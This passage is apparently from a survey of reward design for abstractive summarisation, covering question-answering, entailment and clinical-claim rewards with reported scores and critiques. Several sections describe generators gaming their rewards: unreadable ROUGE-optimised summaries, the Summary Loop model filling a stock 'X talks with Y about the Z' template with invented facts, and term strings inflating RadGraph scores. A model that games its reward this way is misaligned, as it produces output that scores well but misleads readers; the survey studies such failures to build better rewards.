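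The first part is the average log-probability of the correct answers *e\** to the *K* questions. Because of the logarithm, raising the probability of one answer from 0.05 to 0.10 increases this part as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. The second part is the share of the reference's words that the summary contains. The third part counts how often the selection starts or stops. Selecting two phrases from the middle of an article produces four switches and selecting ten isolated words produces twenty, so this part favours continuous phrases. The last part keeps the summary's length near a fraction δ of the input's. With δ at 0.15, the target for a 400-word input is about 60 words.

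On the CNN half of CNN/Daily Mail, the 2018 system scored 11.5 or 11.6 on ROUGE-2, depending on the kind of question, compared with 10.9 for the pointer-generator of See and colleagues. But its task was easy, because it read only the first 100 words of each article and kept about 40. Using more questions didn't help. ROUGE-2 on validation articles was 11.2 with one question per article and 10.8 with five. Arumae and Liu suggest this may be because the inputs and summaries were so short.

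The 2019 system read 400 words and performed less well. When the answers were names, its ROUGE-L on CNN was 19.0, slightly below the 19.3 from copying the first three sentences, although it beat that baseline on Daily Mail (22.4 against 20.0). A version trained only to imitate word labels, with no reward, scored 11.3 on CNN. The improvement over that version can't all be attributed to the questions, because the reward also depends directly on word overlap with the reference.

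A more informative experiment tested the answering network itself. Arumae and Liu gave it different texts and measured the percentage of questions from held-out articles that it answered correctly:

| Missing word | No text | Extract from the label-trained version | Article words found in the reference | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical root | 34.9 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 35.7 |
| Subject or object | 24.4 | 31.2 | 48.6 | 43.3 |
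| Name | 15.8 | 32.7 | 54.0 | 46.3 |

The network correctly predicted about a third of the root words without any accompanying text, and giving it an extract or even the whole input barely improved its accuracy. These questions are a poor test of a summary because the answer can be guessed from the rest of the sentence. Names are harder to guess, so they make better questions, but the network got nearly half of them wrong even with the most helpful text.

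Arumae and Liu also tested whether the summaries helped people. Crowd workers answered three fill-in-the-blank questions per article, with the extract highlighted in the text. They answered correctly 62.3% of the time with the question-trained system, 53.7% with the label-trained version, 52.3% with the pointer-generator's summaries and 87.3% with human summaries. This is better evidence than ROUGE because people answered the questions. However, the questions were the same kind used in training, and each figure comes from a different set of only 20 articles. Readers rated the question-trained extracts and the pointer-generator's summaries equally informative, at 2.14 out of 5.

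In *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*, Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019) applied the idea to generators that write their own text. Their metric, APES, blanks out the names in the reference summary and measures how many a question-answering system can recover from the generated summary. They also trained a generator to maximise APES and reported that its ROUGE scores rose to competitive levels.

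A question-answering metric can compare systems well but individual summaries poorly. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality of a Summary*, found that APES's correlation with human judgments was between 0.58 and 0.73 for whole systems, but between 0.07 and 0.10 for individual summaries. They suspect that averaging over many questions cancels the answering model's errors in their own, similar metric. The arithmetic supports this. If each answer has an even chance of being correct, the share of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(0.25/5) ≈ 0.22 for one summary with five questions, but about 0.007 for the average over 1,000 such summaries.

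Reinforcement learning depends on the scores of individual summaries. Random errors in these scores average out over many samples, but a consistent bias in the answering model towards certain wordings does not.

### Questions from the article

If a reward doesn't need reference summaries, a model can be trained with it on any article. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) creates such a reward by blanking out names in the article instead of the reference. A version of BERT trained on SQuAD, the dataset also used for Pasunuru and Bansal's saliency network, then searches the summary for each missing name. The F1 score measures the word overlap between its answer and the correct one, and the confidence score is the probability it gives to the correct answer.

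Scialom and colleagues compared these scores with the human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Score | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Confidence, questions from the reference | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| F1, questions from the article | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Confidence, questions from the article | 0.33 | 0.31 |

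Confidence on questions from the article did best on both counts, but 0.33 is still a weak correlation. The two human ratings correlated at 0.77, so the rating of a summary's prose predicted its relevance rating far better than any of these metrics did. The rated summaries also included those from Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-only generator, which had broken endings, so part of a metric's correlation could come just from detecting that fault.

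They then fitted a linear formula to the ratings, with the geometric mean of readability and relevance as the target:

$$r = 0.8576\,\text{ROUGE-L} + 2.274\,\text{QA}_{conf} + 0.6413\,\text{QA}_{F1}$$

Both question-answering scores use questions from the article. A rise of 0.10 in confidence adds 0.23 to the reward, as much as a rise of 0.27 in ROUGE-L. The formula was fitted to very few rated samples. The paper gives their number as 100 in one place and 50 in another, and each trial fit used only half of them.

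For the final test, three English speakers gave scores from 1 to 10 to summaries of 50 other CNN/Daily Mail articles. All the trained versions started from the same baseline generator.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Three scores, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Three scores, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
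| Fitted weights, plus validation articles | 38.23 | 6.40 | 6.75 |
| Fitted weights, plus test articles | 37.96 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human-written summaries | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The fitted reward raised relevance from 5.82 to 6.21, a statistically significant gain. Readability fell from 7.07 to 6.96, a difference that could be due to chance. Training on ROUGE-L gave the highest ROUGE-L scores but nearly unreadable summaries.

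The last two trained versions took half of their training examples from articles without references, where only the question-answering scores applied. This raised relevance further, to 6.75 with validation articles and 6.80 with test articles. In the second case, the generator had trained on the same articles it was tested on, though without seeing their references. With validation articles, readability fell significantly below the baseline, so the question-answering scores do not reliably keep summaries readable.

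The fitted formula also misses much of what readers noticed. When Scialom and colleagues applied it to the equal-weight and fitted-weight generators, both scored 136.4 (with scores as percentages), although readers rated them one point apart on readability. The same calculation gives 132.9 for the baseline and 130.6 for the ROUGE-trained generator. The ROUGE-trained generator ranks last, as it should, but its drop from the baseline is smaller than the fitted version's gain, even though its readability fell by almost five points.

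Part of the summaries' readability may also come from ordinary likelihood training. Scialom and colleagues set the mixing weight γ to 0.5 for their question-answering rewards, far below Paulus and colleagues' value. A lower γ gives the likelihood term more weight, here 0.5 instead of 0.0016, yet they take it as evidence that the new rewards don't need that term to keep summaries readable.

Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, did without references altogether. Their method chooses 15 important words in an article, those that are frequent there but rare in other articles, and blanks out every occurrence. A BERT model then reads the summary and fills in the blanks. Coverage is the share of blanks it fills correctly, minus the share it fills correctly with an empty summary:

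$$\text{Coverage}(D,S) = \text{Filled}(D,S) - \text{Filled}(D,\text{empty})$$

Subtracting the empty-summary score matters for interpreting the result, because the model fills a third of the blanks from the surrounding text alone. It doesn't affect training, because the self-critical method Laban and colleagues use compares two summaries of the same article, so the empty-summary term cancels.

Coverage does recognise reworded content. Human-written CNN/Daily Mail summaries score 0.392, more than the 0.315 for an article's first 46 words, although those words come straight from the text. But it takes no account of grammar, so the reward adds a fluency score, based on how probable a language model finds the summary:

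$$r = 5 \times \text{Coverage} + \text{Fluency}$$

Even with the fluency score, the generator found ways to score well with bad summaries. Laban and colleagues added three rules, which they call guard rails, each of which subtracts 2 from the reward when it detects a fault:

- The summary repeats a sequence of three words.
- The summary runs to the length limit without an end marker, which usually leaves a sentence unfinished.
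- The summary follows a stock pattern. In one case, the generator wrote every summary as "X talks with Y about the Z" and filled the slots with names and keywords from the article. The rule looks at the last 100 summaries and applies if one word fills the same position in more than half of them.

A single penalty can cancel the whole reward. Suppose the model fills 10 of 30 blanks without a summary and 18 with it. Coverage is 8/30 ≈ 0.27, and with a fluency of 0.6 the reward is 1.93. One repeated phrase lowers it to −0.07. In the finished models, the three faults appeared in 2%, 5% and 2.5% of summaries. Such rules work well against faults that someone has already noticed, but a generator may produce others.

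The generator reached a ROUGE-L of 34.7 without seeing any human summaries, compared with 36.4 for the pointer-generator, which was trained on all of them. On its own reward, excluding the guard rails, it averaged 2.65, compared with 2.57 for human summaries, but it does not write better than people. Laban read 200 of its summaries without knowing which system had written them and found that 24% contradicted the article and 18% contained a badly formed sentence, compared with 11% and 7% for the pointer-generator.

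The pointer-generator had fewer opportunities for error because it copied passages averaging 25 words, compared with 8 for the new generator. But the coverage score does not discourage false statements that contain the right words. Laban and colleagues note, for example, that the generator often invented facts to fit the stock pattern.

### Questions from the generated summary

Checking a summary's facts requires questions written from the summary. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built a metric called QAGS that uses such questions. One model writes questions about the summary, another answers them from both the summary and the article, and the score measures how well the two sets of answers agree. QAGS matched human judgments of factual consistency substantially better than earlier metrics, but it was too slow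 to serve as a reward.

*Using Question Answering Rewards to Improve Abstractive Summarization* (Gunasekara, Feigenblat and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that requires less computation. It compares the summary with the reference instead of the article, and generates only one question per sentence. Questions from the reference test whether the summary includes the reference's content, while questions from the summary test whether the reference supports the summary's claims. The reward is the average similarity of the answers.

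In one of their examples, the reference summary of a chat says that two people will visit the grandmother of one of them tonight and that the other will buy her chocolate. The generated summary mentions only one visitor and adds a cake.

| Question from | Answer in the question's text | Answer in the other text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | person_1 and person_0 | person_1 | 0.381 |
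| Reference | person_0 | person_0 | 1 |
| Generated summary | tonight | tonight | 1 |
| Generated summary | chocolate and cake | chocolate | 0.5 |

The reward is (0.381 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.72, so both the missing visitor and the invented cake lower it. If the cake had been in the chat but not in the reference, the reward would have been the same.

Gunasekara and colleagues used PPO to train three pretrained generators (GPT-2, BART and PEGASUS) on SAMSum, a collection of chats, and XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. ROUGE rose for all six combinations of generator and dataset. For BART on SAMSum, ROUGE-L went from 44.06 to 46.20. Their other automatic metric also rose, but like the reward, it uses question answering.

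The human study provides more independent evidence. Six language-processing researchers compared summaries from before and after this training, for 30 items from each collection. Three of them judged each item, and the majority decided. The table shows how many items each version won; the rest were ties.

| Generator and collection | More factual: before / after | Better overall: before / after |
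|---|---|---|
| BART, SAMSum | 6 / 16 | 6 / 16 |
| BART, XSum | 1 / 15 | 4 / 18 |
| PEGASUS, SAMSum | 7 / 16 | 4 / 13 |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 5 / 14 | 5 / 14 |

These are the clearest human preferences for any reward in this group, and the direction is the same in all eight comparisons. But the judges saw the reference placed in front of the source, so they could count a claim as factual if only the reference supported it. The reward also measured support from the reference. The study does not compare this reward with a ROUGE reward, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning towards the reference in general.

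Nan, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*, kept the article as the standard of truth and made the check itself faster. In their metric, QUALS, a single model writes a question *q* together with its answer *a* after reading the summary. The same model then calculates how probable that exact question and answer would be if it had read the article instead. LL is the average log-probability per token, and *M* is the number of question–answer pairs:

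$$\text{QUALS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[\text{LL}_{article}(q_i,a_i) - \text{LL}_{summary}(q_i,a_i)\big]$$

For example, BART described the crash of "AirAsia flight 4U 9525". The article was about an AirAsia crash, but the flight number belongs to a Germanwings plane whose crash in the Alps had appeared in the training data. The question about the airline scored −0.054, since the article makes the answer almost as likely as the summary does. The question about the flight scored −2.615. The two scores average −1.33, and the low-scoring question-answer pair shows where the error is.

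Reinforcement learning failed with this reward. After a few hundred REINFORCE updates, BART's summaries were unintelligible, and the model could no longer write questions about them. Gunasekara and colleagues trained BART on a related reward without this problem, possibly because their PPO set-up included a KL penalty, though the rewards also differed.

Nan and colleagues turned to contrastive learning, which raises the probability of good examples and lowers that of bad ones. The good examples, *S*⁺, are the references with the highest QUALS scores. To find the bad ones, *S*⁻, they sampled six summaries per article, took the worst of the six, and kept those with the lowest scores overall. They used only articles that had both a good and a bad example, and minimised

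$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \in S^+}\log p_\theta(s \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{s \in S^-}\log\big(1 - p_\theta(s \mid x)\big)$$

Half of the examples are written by humans, which keeps the generator from learning to produce nonsense. QUALS only selects the examples, so its exact values don't matter as long as it ranks the summaries roughly correctly.

The QAGS score rose from 29.77 to 34.36 on XSum and from 82.84 to 84.75 on CNN/Daily Mail, while ROUGE-L changed by half a point at most. Training on the good examples alone produced about half of these gains. Much of the benefit therefore came from discarding references that contain unsupported facts. XSum has many such references because its "summaries" are the first sentences of the articles.

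QAGS is closely related to QUALS, so it is not an independent check. Scores from FactCC, a classifier that judges factual consistency without using questions, rose from 68.33 to 72.83 on CNN/Daily Mail but fell from 23.64 to 22.42 on XSum. Nan and colleagues blame the classifier for the fall, since it accepts only 21% of XSum's reference summaries.

Human annotators compared 100 pairs of summaries from each collection. They judged the contrastive version more factual in 18 pairs and less factual in 9 on XSum, and more factual in 18 and less factual in 7 on CNN/Daily Mail. Chance alone would produce splits this uneven about 12% of the time for XSum and 4% for CNN/Daily Mail. The improvement is probably real, since both results point the same way, but the annotators saw no difference in roughly three quarters of the pairs. The effect on informativeness was larger on CNN/Daily Mail, where they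 judged the contrastive version more informative in 42 pairs and less informative in 22.

### Cost and errors

Question answering is a slow way to score a summary. Nan and colleagues' implementation of QAGS generates up to 30 questions per summary, and they estimate that scoring a whole training set with it would take 584 days on one GPU. QUALS is 55 times as fast, which would cut this to about 11 days.

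Reinforcement learning multiplies the compute needed because it scores several summaries of each article. If the estimate assumes one summary per article, a single pass with self-critical training, which scores two, would take 21 GPU-days with QUALS. A pass with GRPO in groups of eight, the size Li and colleagues used for their topic reward, would take 85 GPU-days. An entailment classifier that takes the article and summary together as input checks faithfulness with less compute.

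The other way to save time is to ask fewer questions. Gunasekara and colleagues trained each model in about 12 hours on two GPUs because they generated an average of only 2.5 question–answer pairs per summary on SAMSum and 1.4 on XSum. An XSum reward therefore depends on about three answers, counting both directions, so one mistake by the answering model can shift it by a third.

Using only a few questions is a particular problem for GRPO. With two questions marked right or wrong, a summary can score only 0, 0.5 or 1. All the samples in a group will often tie and produce no update, and when they don't tie, a single answer may decide the advantages.

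Scores based on probabilities avoid most ties. Nan and colleagues also tried a version of QUALS that compares the answers word by word instead of using probabilities. This version raised QAGS less than the probability-based one on XSum (to 32.76 rather than 34.36) and very slightly more on CNN/Daily Mail.

Errors also build up from step to step. Suppose, for illustration, that a question is answerable 90% of the time, the answering model is right 80% of the time on each of the two texts, and the comparison recognises matching answers 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, a true statement passes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.55. The choice of components also matters in practice. *QAFactEval* (2021) notes that reported performance differs among metrics with the same basic structure, as do their methods for selecting answers, writing questions, answering them and comparing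 the results.

Comparing answers can fail even when every answer is correct. Gunasekara and colleagues measure similarity by how many characters must change to turn one answer into the other. "Friday" and "Monday" are 50% similar because they share their last three letters, while "UK" and "United Kingdom" are only 14% similar. A generator that wrote the wrong day would get half credit, and one that wrote a correct abbreviation would get almost none.

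Question answering misses some errors because no question tests them. An article in Nan and colleagues' test data reported that 705 government emails and passwords had leaked. BART's original summary gave the number as more than 700,000. The contrastive version changed this to "more than 705", which is still wrong, but a question about the number would probably get the answer "705" from both the article and this summary.

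Larger language models answer questions better, and multiple-choice questions like those in *MaxIM* avoid the need to compare free-form answers. Both also make it easier to answer correctly without the summary. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and a large model may already know the facts in a news article. Questions that the model can answer without help give nearly every summary the same credit, so they use computing time and give the generator almost no training signal. Repeating Arumae and Liu's no-text test before training would identify these questions.

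## Does rewarding entailment by the source make summaries more faithful?

An entailment classifier can check a summary against its article in a single pass, but Pasunuru and Bansal's entailment reward used the reference as the premise. That measures faithfulness to the article only if the article entails the reference. On XSum it usually doesn't, because the references often give names, ages or background that don't appear in the rest of the article. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus et al., 2021) cites an earlier finding that almost 77% of XSum's references contain unsupported information. A generator rewarded for agreeing with such references learns to add these kinds of details whether or not the article contains them.

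Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, removed the reference from the reward and made the article the premise. Their method, RLEF, uses a classifier with 11 billion parameters, built on the language model T5 and trained on general entailment data, not on summaries. It reads the article and the summary and outputs "1" if the first entails the second and "0" if not. The reward is the log-probability of "1", paid at the summary's last token. All earlier tokens get zero. A KL term keeps the generator π_θ close to its starting model π₀, which had already learned to summarise from XSum's references:

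$$r_n = (1-\alpha)\,r^{NLI}_n + \alpha \log\frac{\pi_0(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)}{\pi_\theta(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)}$$

Here *r*^NLI is the entailment reward and α divides the weight between the two terms. Summing over the tokens and dividing by 1 − α gives the KL-penalised objective of the first section, with β = α/(1 − α). Roit and colleagues chose α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, which correspond to β = 0.11 and β = 0.25.

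Suppose the starting model is more likely to produce a summary with an entailment probability of 0.05 than a more careful one with 0.90. The rewards differ by ln 0.90 − ln 0.05 = 2.89. With the weaker penalty, this difference outweighs the penalty until the careful summary's log-probability has risen by 2.89/0.11 ≈ 26. In a 20-token summary, each token can therefore become about 3.7 times as probable, compared with about 1.8 times under the stronger penalty. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.10 to the reward, so most of the training signal comes from summaries that the classifier clearly rejects.

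The algorithm also trains a value network to predict the reward, as PPO does. Roit and colleagues trained this network alone for the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps, because its early errors would otherwise have damaged a generator that could already summarise. They searched for good settings in 24 runs of the 11-billion-parameter generator, which used 1,088 days of processor time on Google's TPU chips.

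### What readers thought of the summaries

Three readers judged each summary, using summaries of 100 XSum articles. They answered yes or no to whether the article supported everything in the summary (attribution), whether the summary captured the main idea (salience) and whether it left out unnecessary detail (conciseness). They answered "no" if there was even a slight fault. The table also includes Q², which is a question-answering metric like QAGS and was not used in the reward. "Filtered" is a generator trained without reinforcement learning on the 60% of XSum's references that the classifier accepted. All four generators have 11 billion parameters.

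| | No reward | Filtered | RLEF, stronger penalty | RLEF, weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier (%) | 63.93 | 74.54 | 83.17 | 94.66 |
| Q² | 41.08 | 43.01 | 48.40 | 54.84 |
| Attribution, readers (%) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Salience, readers (%) | 61.6 | 61.3 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Conciseness, readers (%) | 35.0 | 34.3 | 45.3 | 61.0 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.32 | 43.84 | 44.80 | 41.77 |
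| Length in tokens | 21.69 | 20.74 | 20.14 | 17.72 |

With the weaker penalty, the share of summaries that the classifier accepted rose by 30.7 points, and the share that readers found fully supported rose by 29.3. The classifier accepts nearly 95% of the final summaries and the readers only 57%, but this gap barely changed during training, from 37 points to 38. It would have widened more if the generator had mainly learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. With the stronger penalty, the two gains were less similar, at 19 points with the classifier and 12 with the readers, though each human figure has a margin of error of about 5 points.

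The weaker penalty also gave better results on all three of these questions. ROUGE-1 fell by 3.6 points, which would normally be a warning sign, but the references are a poor standard here. The readers found only 23.6% of them fully supported, a lower share than for the summaries from the generator trained to imitate them. Optimising harder therefore produced better summaries in this range, but the range is narrow, and Roit and colleagues tried no α below 0.1. The version with the weaker penalty also sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of 0.3, which makes less probable words more likely to appear. Higher temperatures went with higher entailment scores in other runs too, so the weaker penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

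The Filtered generator used the same classifier but improved much less. It gained 11 points on the classifier's own measure and 4 points when readers judged the summaries, and the 4-point gain could be due to chance. Filtering removes bad references from the training data but gives the generator no feedback on which of its own summaries are unfaithful.

On Reddit posts, RLEF raised the share of summaries the classifier accepted from 94.11% to 99.39%, and the Q² score from 74.34 to 77.55. The summariser from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained on human preferences for this task, scored 94.56% and 74.19. Roit and colleagues take this as a hint that a general entailment reward can beat a task-specific one. However, the two systems were compared only on automatic scores, not by human readers, and RLEF was trained for entailment.

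### How the summaries changed

To see what the generator had learned, Roit and colleagues tracked its summaries of 200 articles through training with the stronger penalty. They selected 60 for which the classifier's label had changed, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of these, the generator dropped a detail such as a time, a place or a reason. In 13 it replaced a specific statement with a broader one, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. In 16 it changed the claim itself, and in 8 it swapped one person or thing for another. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

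A classifier's verdict can reveal little about a particular fact. In one example, the earlier summary reported two arrests on suspicion of manslaughter after a three-year-old boy died at a water park. The later summary omitted the suspicion of manslaughter and changed the boy's age to four, and the classifier accepted it. At least one of the ages is wrong, and the verdict alone doesn't show which change led the classifier to accept the later summary.

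The errors that remained were mostly small additions. A majority of readers rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the version with the weaker penalty. In 28 of those, the fault was a name, number, place or role that was not in the article. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The classifier had accepted most of these summaries, perhaps because it relied on facts learned in its own training rather than only on the article. Further training on the same reward cannot remove such errors, because the reward does not penalise them.

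With the stronger penalty, the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters kept roughly their original summary length, but the one with 220 million wrote summaries half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is a better safeguard for larger models because they start out giving such degenerate summaries a lower probability. In their main comparison, though, a generator of the smallest size went from 52.44% to 79.90% on entailment while its summaries shrank only from 20.5 tokens to 17.7.

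### Copying more or saying less

A summary that copies its article's sentences can hardly contradict them. *FEQA* (2020) had reported that factual errors become more common as summary sentences depart further from the source's wording. Ladhak and colleagues argued that much of the apparent progress in faithfulness might therefore come from more copying. They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the article, and by density, which reflects how long the copied passages are.

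Ladhak and colleagues compare each system with a control that copies just as much. They sorted training examples into four groups by the coverage of the reference and trained a BART summariser on each group, with no attempt to improve faithfulness. On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, the four controls had coverages of 50%, 61%, 74% and 87%. Annotators judged 72%, 80%, 87% and 89% of their headlines faithful, respectively. A method improves what Ladhak and colleagues call effective faithfulness only if it scores above the curve through these four points.

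The values in the last two columns below are linear interpolations between neighbouring controls. Loss truncation drops the training examples with the highest loss. DAE training ignores reference words that a factuality model labels unsupported. The selector keeps whichever of the four controls' outputs a fine-tuned classifier labels faithful, then picks the one that copies least from the source.

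| System | Coverage | Faithful (%) | Control at the same coverage (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.12 | 83.33 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.23 | 86.33 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Loss truncation and DAE training both beat ordinary BART by three points or more, but neither beats a generator that simply copies as much as it does. The differences are small for a sample of 200 articles, and on WikiHow, a collection of how-to instructions, DAE training scored above the curve. Greater faithfulness doesn't always require more copying. When human judgments replaced the classifier in choosing among the four outputs, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful, at a coverage of only 64%. The selector had missed some faithful rewordings because of the classifier's errors.

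RLEF's summaries look more extractive by these measures. With the weaker penalty, coverage rose from 68.93% to 75.03% and density from 0.79 to 0.98. A density near 1 means that the summaries don't habitually copy whole phrases. Coverage is harder to interpret, because it rises when the generator removes an invented name as well as when it copies a word. Multiplying coverage by length shows that the average summary went from about 15.0 words found in the article and 6.7 others to 13.3 and 4.4. Coverage rose because the generator cut a larger share of the other words than of the article's words.

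On Gigaword's curve, a 6.1-point rise in coverage goes with a gain of about 3 points in faithfulness, a small part of the 29 that readers reported. WikiHow's controls give much steeper rates, at which the same rise would go with a gain of 11 to 25 points. Nobody has drawn such a curve for XSum, so copying could explain anything from a little to most of the gain, although the word counts make the high figure unlikely.

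RLEF's summaries became 18% shorter, which certainly contributed to the gain in attribution because a shorter text has fewer places for errors. If every token had the same independent chance of introducing an error, the shortening alone would have raised attribution from 27.3% to about 35%. The generator did better than that because it dropped the riskiest details first. Salience and conciseness ratings also improved, but neither would reflect the loss of a useful secondary fact, since salience covered only whether the main idea was present and conciseness favoured omission. Losing such facts may be acceptable in one-sentence news summaries, but in a medical report a missing detail can be as serious as a false one.

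### Radiology reports

Radiologists describe an X-ray in a "findings" section and then summarise the important points in an "impression". Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, trained a generator to write the impression from the findings. About 30% of the summaries from an earlier system contained factual errors. Their factual reward uses CheXpert, a rule-based program that records whether a report describes conditions such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and is the share of conditions on which the generated and human-written summaries agree. The loss also includes a ROUGE-L reward and ordinary likelihood training.

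Zhang and colleagues compared the generated summary with the human summary, not with the findings. This is safer than on XSum, because a radiologist wrote each human summary as a summary of those findings. But the score is coarse. On the Stanford data, one of two hospital datasets, it covers eight conditions and a "no finding" label. If the human summary reports two of the conditions and the generated one reports none, they disagree on those two conditions and on the label, but the generator still scores 6/9 ≈ 0.67. For evaluation, Zhang and colleagues therefore used an F1 score calculated for each condition over the whole test set, which gives no credit for always reporting that a rare disease is absent.

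| Training | Factual F1, Stanford | Factual F1, Rhode Island | ROUGE-L, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 55.9 | 69.3 | 46.6 |
| ROUGE reward | 63.2 | 73.3 | 49.5 |
| Factual reward | 65.9 | 75.4 | 48.0 |
| Both rewards | 64.5 | 74.8 | 49.3 |

Rewarding ROUGE alone produced most of the improvement, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. It probably helped by discouraging stock phrases. After training on next-word prediction, 34% of the model's summaries in the Stanford validation data contained the phrase "no significant interval change", compared with 17% of the human ones. Training with both rewards lowered the model's figure to 24%. The factual reward added only 2 or 3 points when used instead of ROUGE and less than 2 when used alongside it.

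Two radiologists compared summaries of 50 Stanford cases without knowing their origin. They judged summaries from the generator trained with both rewards more factually correct than those from the generator without reinforcement learning in 31% of comparisons, and less correct in 14%. They judged them more fluent in only 7% and less fluent in 33%. On overall quality, they preferred the generator trained with both rewards by 48% to 28%, and rated it about level with the human summaries (44% to 39%). They did not see summaries from the ROUGE-trained generator, so their ratings are weak evidence of what the factual reward specifically contributed. CheXpert records only whether a condition is present, so it also can't catch a wrong size or an exaggerated severity.

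Later rewards check more of the content. RadGraph, a program that extracts medical terms and the relations between them, can detect whether a report links "small" to the right finding. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) combines a RadGraph score with one based on CheXbert, a learned successor to CheXpert, and gives rare conditions extra weight. *RadHiera* (2025) adds a reward that needs no reference. The reward is 1 if every condition named in the impression also appears in the generated findings, and 0 otherwise. This discourages diagnoses that the findings don't mention, but an impression that names no condition automatically scores 1, so the reward is safe only when combined with others that penalise omissions. A more detailed extractor also doesn't necessarily make a better reward. *REVA-PO* (2026) found that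 incoherent strings of medical terms could raise the RadGraph score, and that training on BLEU gave better results on most other measures.

### Recent summarisers

Large language models make fewer mistakes than the summarisers of 2018 to 2021, so a faithfulness reward has less to correct. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, show this with four generators on XSum. They take two similar summaries of an article and score both with two metrics that need little compute, one based on entailment and one on sentence similarity. If the metrics disagree about which summary is better, which happens about 30% of the time, they discard the pair. The generator then learns from the remaining pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred summary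 relative to the other without a separate reward model. They avoid using a metric's score directly as a reward because in early trials this often made the generator lose its existing abilities, unless both generator and metric were large, which fits the collapse of RLEF's smallest model.

AlignScore, an entailment-based metric not used in training, rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART on XSum. It rose from 86.1 to 88.7 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 82.5 to 83.2 for a distilled DeepSeek model. Discarding pairs on which the two training metrics disagreed helped BART, which scored only 78.5 when trained on both metrics with all pairs kept, and 79.7 when trained on the entailment metric alone. But AlignScore and the entailment metric used in training may miss the same errors, and no human judged the results. When ChatGPT compared overall quality on XSum, it preferred the new Llama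 and DeepSeek summaries to the originals only 42% and 39% of the time, citing the greater detail in the originals. RLEF showed the same trade-off between faithfulness and detail, but here the judge penalised the omissions.

Including recall in the reward penalises omissions. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o splits the conversation and the note into single claims. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note contains. The reward is ten times their harmonic mean, F1.

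Suppose a conversation contains 20 claims. A note with only 5 of them and no errors has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. A note with 16 claims, 14 of them correct, has a precision of 0.875, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.78. F1 favours the second note, whereas a reward for faithfulness alone would favour the first. One version of the method also sets the reward to zero whenever F1 is below 0.6. That version reached nearly the same final scores in two passes through the data instead of three.

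Precision rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and recall from 0.65 to 0.69, so the generator did not become more accurate by leaving things out. However, it was trained on these same measures, with the same model extracting the claims. In a separate check on a second dataset, GPT-5 preferred the trained generator's notes for completeness and brevity and counted fewer invented statements in them, but its preferences on factuality were almost evenly split. In their abstract, Jhaveri and colleagues nevertheless claim a higher preference for factuality. No clinician evaluated the notes.

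Rewarding usefulness carries the opposite risk. *MaxIM* points out that a summariser rewarded only for helping a model answer later questions can invent plausible text that happens to lead to the right answers. To prevent this, it adds a term that favours summaries that depend strongly on the input. Other researchers combine several qualities in one reward. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) combines a faithfulness score with two human-preference scores for Reddit summaries. Song, Liu and colleagues' *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) trains on consistency, coherence, relevance and fluency together, and reports that the resulting 7-billion-parameter model performs about as well as GPT-4 with shorter summaries.

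Most of these results depend on automatic judges, whose accuracy varies with the task. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested reference-free methods on short hotel descriptions and found correlations of up to 0.67 with human judgments. *TrueBrief* (2026), which trains small summarisers with DPO, checked its faithfulness score on human-annotated summaries. Summaries without invented content averaged 0.97 and those with it averaged 0.81, although some summaries with invented content got a perfect score.

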